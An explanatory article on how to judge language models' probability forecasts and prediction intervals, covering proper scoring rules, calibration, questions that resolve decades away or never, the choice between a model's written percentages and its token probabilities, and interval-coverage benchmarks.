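# How to judge language models' forecasts about the distant future and about questions that may never be settled

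## What makes a probability forecast good, and why can't distant questions be graded?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a probability for almost any statement about the future. Suppose a model gives a 55% probability that more than ten billion people will be alive on 1 January 2060, and a 90% probability that the population that day will be between 9.3 and 10.7 billion. The 55% is a probability forecast, and the range is a prediction interval, which has a stated probability of containing the true value.

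The usual way to judge such numbers is to collect many of them, wait for the events, and compare them with what happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard, but point out that even for ordinary questions it can take months or years, which is too slow for comparing new models as they appear. For the population question, the wait is thirty-three years. A long-horizon question is one like this, whose answer arrives only years or decades after the forecast. To resolve a question is to settle it as yes, no or a number by its stated criteria, and an unresolvable question is one that nobody will ever be able to settle this way.

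### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) makes the more general claim that the probabilities in a set of forecasts should add up to the number of events that occur. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to each of a hundred events, about sixty should happen, though you can't tell from the sum which sixty.

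Calibration alone is useful to someone who faces the same stakes repeatedly. In Höltgen's example, getting wet is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella on a dry day, so it makes sense to take the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated, no other threshold gives a lower total loss over the whole run of days.

But calibration alone does not make a forecast good. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) imagines a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 50% every evening. Another has a crystal ball, says 0% or 100%, and is always right. Both are calibrated, but only the second has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Dawid shows the first forecaster's weakness by checking calibration on a subset of days, such as the odd-numbered ones, when it rains every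 time but the forecast is still 50%.

A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly picked event that did not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that the AUROC depends only on ranking, so it doesn't change if every probability is inflated by the same amount. They also checked the technical reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. So a user who wants to know how often events happen when a model gives them a 55% chance will usually not find the answer in the developer's documents.

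### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. If *p* is the probability and *y* is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², averaged over questions, and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

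| Probability given | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. By the forecaster's own lights the event happens with probability *q*, costing (1 − *p*)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − *q*, costing *p*². The expected score is

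*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the report. The first term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the lowest expected score only by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 90% and 0.30 from saying 100%.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between *p* and *y*, the person who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4*p* and would minimize it by forecasting 100%. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, also lacks the property, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

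Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, give the standard way to split the Brier score into parts, in which the score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always reports the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, so it depends on the questions and not the forecaster. An example from Paleka and colleagues shows that a forecaster can be less well calibrated but score better overall. A hundred cardinals enter a conclave and one is elected pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help identify the next pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five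 of the 10% forecasts comes true. Uncertainty is 0.0099 for both forecasters, and this is the first one's score, because their miscalibration and discrimination are both zero. The second forecaster's score adds 0.0005 for miscalibration and subtracts 0.0019 for discrimination, giving 0.0085, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

Where the two scores really part company is on rare events, which matter a good deal in forecasts of catastrophe. Let one forecaster give a disaster 1% and another 0.01%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.9998, hardly different, while their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. If it does not happen, neither rule separates them by much. An average Brier score over a mixed set of questions therefore mostly reflects the ones near 50%. (Interval scores apply the same principle to ranges.)

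### Why some questions never get a grade

All of this needs outcomes, and there are several different reasons why an outcome may be missing.

The most obvious reason distant questions can't be graded is that their dates have not come. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written because the grant-making foundation wanted to know how far to trust ten-year forecasts, notes that each proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce results. Even after the date passes, sources can disagree about the answer. For example, a 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers who later checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

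Other forecasts are conditional. Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance at 22% that, if the human population falls below 400 million by 2100, extinction will follow within twenty years. If the population doesn't fall that far by 2100, this forecast can't be graded.

Counterfactual questions can't be fully graded even in hindsight, because only one of the outcomes they compare ever happens. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Policymakers want to know what a mandate would do if it took effect at once with everything else held equal. Asking forecasters how many people will die if the government mandates masks, and how many if it doesn't, won't isolate that effect, because governments may be most likely to impose a mandate when deaths are already high. A forecaster who is convinced that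 masks save lives could therefore honestly predict more deaths with a mandate than without. Much of what people want to know about 2060 is also counterfactual, such as how much warmer the world would be without a particular treaty.

Vague wording can also make a forecast hard to grade. Open Philanthropy quotes a forecast from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. It also quotes one from 1964 that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes that true in quite different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Careful drafting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the rate at which human-written Metaculus questions are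 annulled as a baseline for its 1,499 machine-written ones, and Paleka and colleagues note that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially. Language models remove one obstacle that Open Philanthropy met in the old forecasts, which rarely came with a stated degree of confidence. A model will always give a percentage, but it will do so even when the question is too vague to grade.

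The last case is a Metaculus question by the user jzima (2017) about human extinction by 2100. The forecast stands at 1%, and the site has scheduled the question to resolve in January 2100. If the answer is yes, nobody will be there to record it, so the question can only be scored if the answer is no. A forecast that gives extinction a probability of *p* would then get a Brier score of *p*², which is lowest when *p* is zero. The Brier score normally rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe, but here it rewards them for reporting zero even if they think extinction is possible.

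### How little a few outcomes reveal

Even if distant questions eventually resolve, a short list of outcomes is weak evidence about the forecasts. Suppose a model gave a 10% probability to each of twenty independent events. If 10% is right, there is a 12% chance that none of them happens (0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times). That chance is 1% if the true rate is 20%, and 82% if the true rate is 1%. So if none happens, the result counts against 20%, but it also favours 1% over the model's 10%. If exactly two happen, the number expected at 10%, the result has a probability of 29% if the true rate is 10% and 14% if it is 20%. Twenty resolved questions would then favour the model's 10% over 20% by only about two to one.

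Höltgen gives an upper bound on the chance that a sample of questions will hide most of a forecaster's average error. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are 20 percentage points too high on average across a whole population of questions. In a random sample of 200 of those questions, the chance that the average error will look smaller than 5 points is at most about 10%. The bound falls to 0.4% for 500 questions, but for 20 questions it is 80%, which is too high to be much use.

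The bound also assumes that the sample comes from the same population as the questions one cares about, which is its weak point for distant questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, about forecasts of human-level AI, a one-time event on which no forecaster has a record. A person may be well calibrated on whether a system will reach a given test score by next year and badly calibrated on when machines will match people in all areas. A good record on the first kind of question is some evidence of skill on the second, but nobody knows how much.

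Questions about 2100 are also not independent, because their outcomes share one history. Suppose twenty of them all depend on whether a great war comes first, and the war has a 10% chance. All twenty events happen if the war comes, and none happen otherwise. An honest forecaster gives each event 10% and has a 90% chance of an excellent Brier score of 0.01 and a 10% chance of a very poor 0.81, for an expected score of 0.09. A rival who gives every event 0% has a worse expected score, 0.10, but beats the honest forecaster nine times out of ten.

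Real questions are less strongly correlated, but even a moderate correlation removes most of the information that a large set of questions would otherwise provide. If the outcomes of *n* questions have a correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information on a forecaster's average error as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred questions carry less information than five independent ones, and adding more questions never raises the figure above five.

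Paleka and colleagues describe the same effect in forecasting contests. In September 2024, many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. A forecaster who treated one winner as certain had a fair chance of finishing first, and a better chance than one who weighed both possibilities. They recommend testing over several separate periods, so that no single election or pandemic dominates the results. This is good advice for forecasts a year ahead, but there have been only three separate seventy-five-year periods since 1800, too few for this approach to work at that horizon.

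### What it can mean to judge a single forecast

We can't measure the correct probability for a question like the one given 55% for 2060, but we can for questions about a simulated world. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models about simulated worlds, including cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity. They ran each city to a certain year, gave the models a written report on its state, and then replayed the future a thousand times with different random seeds. The share of replays in which an event occurs is its true probability, so the term (*p* − *q*)² from the derivation above can be measured. On rare events, which happened in 1.5% of replays on average, all 24 models' forecasts were too high, with means between 5% and 30%. Waiting for real disasters would not have shown this as clearly. It may not carry over to the real world, though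 the same researchers did find a different failure, upper estimates that were too low, both in a strategy game and in historical measles data.

Real events can't be rerun to measure their probabilities, and Dawid argues that forecasters can do without true probabilities. Suppose one weather forecaster knows only when it rained in the past, and another also knows the temperature and the wind. On days when the first says 40%, the second might say 20% on some and 65% on others, averaging 40%. Both can be calibrated and still disagree about tomorrow. Neither is wrong, because each probability is relative to the information behind it. Dawid proves that two forecasters with the same information must agree in the long run if both pass every calibration test that this information allows. But the result would still hold if a finite number of their forecasts were changed, so it doesn't determine the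 probability of any single event. Work in machine learning reaches similar conclusions. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes that data can refute a model's average over a large group of cases but cannot measure the probability of a single case, which has at most one outcome. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) adds that no finite amount of data can verify that an ordinary forecaster, whose method involves no randomness, is calibrated case by case.

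The 55% forecast will be scored against a single outcome. If 9.8 billion people are alive in 2060, it gets a Brier score of 0.30 and a rival model's 45% gets 0.20, but that difference is little evidence of which model made better use of what was known in 2026. A single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Judging a lone forecast before its date therefore means judging how well the method that produced it does on other questions, whether it takes account of the available evidence, and whether its probabilities are consistent with one another. Dawid concludes only that if a forecaster's probabilities have held up in suitable tests, others may place "some limited confidence" in the next one.

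Researchers can evaluate a model's forecasting without waiting for distant questions to resolve. They can count how often its intervals contain values that are already known, or enter it in tournaments on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Pastcasting asks a model to forecast past events without information from after a chosen date, although a model trained on later text may already contain the answers. Proxy resolution grades a distant forecast by the outcome of a nearer event that seems to bear on it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a similar approach using clusters of early-warning signs. Consistency checks test whether forecasts on related questions can all be right. A proxy score compares a forecast with the combined forecast of other people or models instead of the outcome. Simulated worlds supply true probabilities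 immediately, but only for events in the simulation.

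## Which number is the model's forecast: the one it writes or the one in its token probabilities?

For most purposes, the best number to use as a model's forecast is the percentage it writes, averaged over several separate runs, although the research comparing the alternatives deals mostly with questions about facts rather than forecasts. A model that writes "55%" for the question about ten billion people in 2060 also gives some probability to writing 50%, 60% and other figures. If the user asks for a plain yes or no, it gives some probability to "yes". If the user asks the same question again, it may write 40% or 65%. Any of these numbers could count as its forecast, and they would get different scores, so anyone testing a model has to choose one before the outcome is known.

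### How a model arrives at a written percentage

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step, its output layer gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into token probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results so they add up to one. The software then either picks the most likely token every time (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

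The percentage a model writes is its verbalized confidence, and it doesn't show the other numbers the model could have written. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to writing "10%", 30% to "20%" and 10% to "50%". The probability-weighted mean is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 17%. Greedy decoding always writes 10% and random sampling writes it six times out of ten, but neither ever writes 17%.

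*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recovers the whole distribution by applying softmax to the logits of only the tokens from "0" to "100". This gives each number a weight, and the mean follows as above. Many models, however, write a two-digit number as two tokens. For these, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) adds ten times the expected tens digit to the expected units digit. The result is approximate because standard interfaces return the units-digit probabilities only for the tens digit that the model actually wrote. If a model gives equal weight to 19% and 20%, the true mean is 19.5%, but the formula gives 24% when the model writes 19% and 15% when it writes 20%. Forecasts below 10% need extra care, since a first token of "5" may mean 5% or be the start of 50%.

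The mean scores better on average than a number drawn at random. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that the expected squared error of a random draw equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance of the draws. In the example, the variance is 0.014. If the event doesn't happen, reporting the mean of 17% gets a Brier score of 0.029, and drawing a number gets 0.043 on average. If it does happen, the scores are 0.689 and 0.703. However, the mean does not always beat the most likely number, which is 10% here. Reporting 10% has a better expected score than reporting 17% whenever the true chance of the event is below 13.5%.

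The standard deviation in the example is about 12 percentage points, and it is tempting to read this as "17%, give or take 12". But Li and colleagues prove that when training minimizes the Brier score averaged over these weights, the ideal model puts all its weight on the single number nearest to the true probability. An ideal forecaster of fair coin tosses would write 50% with no spread at all. The spread therefore shows how firmly the model settles on a number, and says nothing about how uncertain the event is. (A prediction interval for the population itself is a different thing, which the next section takes up.)

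Written numbers are also coarse. When Merdjanovska and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model sort film-review sentences into positive and negative, the model used only eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Weighting the digits by their token probabilities gave at least 630 distinct values on each of four datasets. Average AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.661 to 0.670. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy within bands of similarly confident answers, barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. Weighting the digits breaks ties, which improves discrimination a little, but it does not correct overconfidence.

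Models that reason at length before answering also tend to state the same few confidence levels. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per mathematics question from three such models. The models stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and they gave high numbers to wrong answers too. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever is rewarded, didn't remove the clustering even when the reward favoured calibration, because it can't reinforce a figure like 20% if the model almost never writes it. After such training, one model's accuracy fell by 39.1% between an easier and a harder test, while its mean confidence fell by only 9.7%. These figures measure confidence in the model's own answers, so they don't show that models can't write low probabilities for events,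 since 95% confidence in "no" is a 5% forecast. They do give some reason to suspect that a familiar round number reflects habit as much as evidence.

### Why the probability of "yes" measures something else

One can ask a model whether more than ten billion people will be alive on 1 January 2060 and read off the token probability of "yes", instead of asking it to write a probability. One can also propose an answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true". Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that such numbers are not estimates of an event's chance unless someone has trained the model to make them so.

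Their argument depends on what each stage of training rewards. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in text, and the training loss is the log score with its sign reversed. The log score is a proper scoring rule, so training pushes token probabilities towards honest forecasts of the next token. These can differ from the probabilities of events because what people write is a skewed record of what happens. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. One event can also have several wordings, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", which split its probability between them.

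Later training rewards good answers, which also distorts the token probabilities. If a coin lands heads 55% of the time, a model that says "heads" on 55% of occasions is right 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), while one that always says "heads" is right 55% of the time. Rewarding accuracy therefore pushes the token probability of "heads" towards 100%. Likewise, a model that would put the chance of ten billion people at 55% should answer "yes" almost every time. Wagner and Abend say that researchers who call this overconfidence are making a category error. When the user asks for the probability itself, accuracy and honesty no longer conflict, because the probability is the answer.

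This settles what the numbers mean, but not whether they are well calibrated. Wagner and Abend concede that written probabilities are often badly calibrated, and regard this as a fault that further training can fix. Developers can also train a token probability to have a chosen meaning. Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens, H and L, and define confidence as the probability of H divided by the combined probability of H and L. They then train the model to make this ratio predict whether its answer is right. On mathematics and code, the ratio was better calibrated than the methods they tested that write confidence as text. But the training took thousands of answers that a computer could check, and long-horizon questions supply none.

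### What changes when the model reasons first

Every token probability depends on the text before it. In a reasoning model, that text includes a long chain of reasoning, so the probabilities for the final number describe what the model would write after that particular chain. Another run on the 2060 question might start from African fertility instead of Chinese ageing and arrive at a different number.

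Suppose a model's reasoning leads to a forecast of 10% in six runs out of ten, 20% in three and 50% in one, and that by the end of each run the model puts 99% of its probability on the number it has reached. The digit probabilities from any one run will show almost no spread, although the forecasts differ between runs with a standard deviation of 12 points. The total variance is the average variance within runs plus the variance between the runs' means, and the digit probabilities from a single run show only the variance within that run.

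Experiments support this account. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, asked a model to reason and answer repeatedly with its earlier answers still in view. The first answer was meaningfully uncertain, but after one more round the token probabilities were close to 100%. This toy experiment was deliberately extreme, and the effect should be weaker within a single chain of reasoning. The added confidence also doesn't prove that the reasoning is good. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that on mathematical and logical problems, token uncertainty falls in much the same way along correct and incorrect chains, although the two differ enough in places to help predict which answers are right.

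The remedy is to run the model on the question several times, starting afresh each time, and average the written numbers. The Brier score of the average always equals the average Brier score of the runs minus the variance between them, so averaging can't do worse than picking a run at random. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a forecasting system of that name, reports that the gain was large in practice and that small refinements of the simple average added little. In the example above, the mean of ten runs would still have a standard error of nearly 4 points. Averaging also doesn't correct errors that every run shares, such as those from starting with the same outdated fertility figures.

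How much a model's forecasts differ between runs depends on the task. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), researchers asked a model three times for the forecast matching each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance lay between the responses. The other 4% lay between repeated calls, which makes their standard deviation about a fifth of the overall one. If the forecasts varied widely across responses, repeated calls could still differ noticeably on any one of them.

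### Why studies disagree about which signal is better calibrated

Research on factual questions has given conflicting answers. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that for chatbots tuned on human feedback, written confidence was better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities. The same year, Xiong and colleagues got better results from agreement among sampled answers than from written confidence. In 2024, Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better on less common questions. All these studies used models that are now several generations old.

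Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that much of the conflict could come from how researchers measure the token probability. They took five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions, which makes twenty combinations with 734 to 1,155 questions each. One prompt asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Kim and Kang then held the guess, the written probability and the grading fixed, and changed only the text in front of the guess when they read its token probability. (For a guess of several tokens they used the geometric mean.)

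| Signal, for the same answers | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The same, with "Answer:" moved into the model's reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the guess | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Written confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better after the bare question, but token probability does so better after the original prompt, where its AUROC improved in all twenty combinations. The steady ECE is misleading. The average token probability rose from 0.15 after the bare question, where it was mostly too low, to 0.73 after the original prompt, where it was always too high, and the errors happen to be similar in size. Within individual combinations, changing the context moved the ECE difference between the two signals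 by 0.287 on average, compared with an original difference of 0.304. Counting only statistically clear cases, the better signal switched in eight of the twenty combinations on ECE and also in eight on AUROC.

Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. A prompt that asked only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, removed the written number's advantage in AUROC. The shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. When the models chose a lettered option, the shift in AUROC was much smaller, averaging 0.043, and never changed which signal was better. Yes-or-no forecasts resemble this format more than free text, so the problem may be milder for them, but Kim and Kang tested neither forecasts nor models that reason before answering.

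They also found weaknesses in written confidence. When they supplied an answer and asked only for its probability, a correct answer got 11 points more in the dataset's standard wording than under an accepted alternative name. A correct answer got only 6 points more on average than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs both got the same probability.

The gap between written confidence and token probability can also depend on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. In English, the two signals were about equally well calibrated. In the African languages, the expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) was 0.561 for written confidence and 0.429 for token probability. The two signals came from separate prompts, which led to the same choice only 73% of the time, but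 the difference remained on the questions where the choices matched. The poor calibration may be partly because the questions were harder for the models in the African languages, where accuracy was half the English figure. Even in English, token probability hardly separated right answers from wrong ones on the hardest tenth of questions, with an AUROC of 0.54.

In Grimbly's results, fitting a simple correction curve on questions with known answers cut the ECE in African languages to about 0.05 for token probability and 0.04 for written confidence, but it could not improve the ranking of the answers. Where outcomes exist, a tester can therefore choose the signal with better discrimination and correct its calibration afterwards, but questions about 2060 have no outcomes yet to fit a curve to.

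### Signals inside the network

If neither number tracks accuracy well, the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, may be a better guide. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes, simple formulas that turn activations into a prediction. One probe estimated how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, its estimates correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt didn't mention confidence. The model's written confidence reflected little of this information. A second probe predicted that written confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04.

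Asking the model to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same answer made this worse. With a different way of finding the two directions, their similarity reached +0.26 when the model rated its chances without solving the problem, and fell to −0.63 when it did both. Miao and Ungar recommend asking for confidence separately, which is sensible for mathematics but hard to apply to forecasting, where working out the probability is the problem to solve.

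A model's written confidence isn't a copy of its token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations near the answer in Google's Gemma model explained 38% of the variance in written confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities explained.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several confidence signals from a small Gemma model on the same 1,000 trivia questions. Written confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, little better than chance, and was close to the maximum for nearly 98% of the answers. The spread of the first token's probabilities reached 0.701, and the best probe reached 0.837. Sampling ten answers to each question reached 0.999, but this overstates how well the method would work without an answer key, because Cacioli counted how many of the ten were correct. Probes also depend on an answer key,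 because they are trained on answers marked right or wrong. For distant events, they would have to be trained on other questions, and the pattern they learned might not carry over.

### From known facts to future events

There is good reason to doubt that it will. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it would not. Doubt about Nigeria's population in 1990 is epistemic, because the model either has learned the figure or hasn't, and a search would help. The 2060 question involves both kinds. A model may lack the latest fertility data, but nobody can look up whether there will be a pandemic in 2045.

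If a model gives the same answer to a trivia question in ten runs, that is good evidence that it has learned the fact. Agreement among yes-or-no forecasts is harder to interpret. If an event has a 10% chance, a model that weighs the evidence perfectly should answer "no" in all ten runs, and anyone who reads this agreement as confidence will put the chance at zero. Ten runs that each write 10% agree just as closely but preserve the estimate. Averaging written probabilities is therefore a reasonable way to combine forecasts, unlike counting yes-or-no answers.

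Few studies have compared the forecasts models write with their token probabilities on real forecasting questions. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item, and found neither signal clearly better. The best model's forecast moved the same way as the human crowd's in 35% of cases when measured by its written confidence and 34% when measured by its token probabilities. But the token measure averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, which is not the probability of "yes". The study also compared the models' forecasts with the crowd's, not with outcomes, so it can't show which signal was more accurate.

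Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, tested forecasts against actual outcomes. As in the 17% example, their system weights each percentage that OpenAI's GPT-4o might write by its token probability. It reports the weighted standard deviation as the forecast's uncertainty. They generated 150 forecasts on 15 topics in February 2024 and checked them about 240 days later. On the 72 forecasts they kept for testing, the system's Brier score was 0.186, compared with 0.236 for plain GPT-4o and 0.25 for always saying 50%.

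The result is encouraging for the system but is weak evidence about token probabilities. The system also searched for news and trends and corrected its output with a curve fitted to the other half of the resolved forecasts, while plain GPT-4o did neither. Soru and Marshall did not run the same system with the most likely written number in place of the weighted mean, which would have isolated the gain. The system may also have had help from later news. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the system must have computed its probabilities after February, and Soru and Marshall describe no cut-off date for the news search.

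### What users can see, and what a disagreement means

Users can get written confidence from any model, and can measure the spread across runs by asking the same question repeatedly. Token probabilities are harder to get. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI's and Anthropic's Claude interfaces among those that don't return them, yet Soru and Marshall's system used them for GPT-4o, so access evidently depends on the model and the date as well as the company. Some interfaces return only the few most likely tokens, which can leave out rare high or low numbers that would change the mean. Users who can't get token probabilities can approximate the distribution by asking many times. This method is better for reasoning models anyway, because it includes the variation between chains of reasoning. Activations can be used only if the developer publishes the model's weights or runs the probe itself.

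Suppose a model writes 55% for the 2060 question, gives "yes" a token probability of 97%, and writes anything from 35% to 70% over ten new runs. The 55% and 97% are consistent, since a model trained to give the likelier answer should strongly favor "yes" even when its forecast is only 55%. The spread between runs is more informative, because it shows that the 55% was partly chance and that another model's 50% on a single run is no evidence that the two models' forecasts really differ. It is also a reason to report the average and range of the runs.

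None of this shows whether 55% is too high or too low. If two signals estimate the same chance and differ, at least one must be wrong, but the difference doesn't show which, and both may be too high or both too low. Close agreement doesn't show that they are right either, because all the signals come from the same training data and can share its mistakes. To choose between them, the user needs to test each one on resolved questions, with the same model, prompt and way of reading the number that they will use for 2060.

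## Do models' intervals contain the truth as often as they claim?

Models' intervals usually contain the truth less often than they claim. In a test of eleven models published in April 2026, 90% intervals contained the true value between 62% and 79% of the time. Some newer models come close to their stated rate, but on a narrower kind of question, predicting the results of economics experiments. Language models are too new for anyone to have checked their intervals over decades, so evidence about their forecasts for 2060 has to come from shorter-range forecasts and from how the intervals widen for later dates.

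### How to score a range

Coverage is the share of prediction intervals that contain the true value. About ninety out of a hundred 90% intervals should contain it. By convention, the forecaster leaves a 5% chance on each side, so a 90% interval of 9.3 to 10.7 billion for the world's population in 2060 means a 5% chance of fewer than 9.3 billion people and a 5% chance of more than 10.7 billion.

Coverage alone rewards useless width. A forecaster who answers "between zero and a trillion" to nine questions out of ten, and gives an absurdly narrow range for the tenth, gets a coverage of about 90% without telling anyone anything. The Winkler interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, charges for width as well as for misses. For an interval from *l* to *u* with a stated probability of 1 − *α*, and a true value of *y*, the score is

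*S* = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (*l* − *y* if *y* is below *l*, *y* − *u* if *y* is above *u*, otherwise 0).

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, *α* is 0.1, so each unit of distance between the truth and the range adds 20 to the score. If the truth is 250, a range of 100 to 200 scores 100 for its width plus 20 × 50 for the miss, or 1,100. A range of 50 to 300 scores only its width, 250. If the truth were 150, the narrower range would have the better score, 100 compared with 250.

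The factor 2/*α* makes this a proper scoring rule. Suppose the forecaster raises the upper end by one small unit. The penalty for width rises by one unit, and the penalty for missing falls by 20 units if the truth lies higher. The increase and the expected reduction balance when the chance of a higher truth is 1 in 20, so the best upper end is the 95th percentile of what the forecaster believes. By the same argument, the best lower end is the 5th percentile.

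The score is in the units of the question, so when scores are averaged over many questions, a miss of 50 million people would far outweigh a miss of two percentage points of inflation. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) therefore takes logarithms of both ends and of the truth before scoring, so that the score depends only on ratios. With natural logarithms, the range of 100 to 200 scores 5.2 when the truth is 250, and would score the same if all three numbers were a million times larger. Logarithms keep numbers in the same order, so the 5th and 95th percentiles are still the best ends to give. But zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so this method doesn't work for quantities such as net migration, which can be negative.

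### A thousand questions from the news

Qin and Andriushchenko generated their benchmark's 1,000 numerical questions from news articles. The questions have resolution dates between September 2025 and January 2026, and all the models tested have knowledge cutoffs before September 2025. One question asked for the size of the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. Another asked how many deaths officials would confirm by October 2025 from an Air India crash in June, so some questions test a model's ability to find information as much as its ability to forecast.

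Each model answered in three settings: with only the question, with some added background, and with unlimited searches of about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025. In the search setting, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, 61.5%. With this many questions, chance moves each figure by about three points either way, which could change the order of the leaders but is too little to explain why every model fell short of 90%.

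Background information generally improved both coverage and the interval score. Search helped open-weight models most, which suggests that they had lacked information and that the strongest models' errors had other causes. Coverage was about 86% on questions where a model searched once and 65% where it searched five times, probably because models searched more on harder questions.

Most models' intervals contained the true answer more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000, and for several models less than half the time. Part of this drop comes from sorting questions by their true answers, which puts unexpectedly large outcomes in the top group. Still, the drop is a reason to ask a model for the 2060 population twice, once in people and once in billions. If the two ranges differ, the difference comes from how the model handles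 large numbers rather than from its knowledge of demography.

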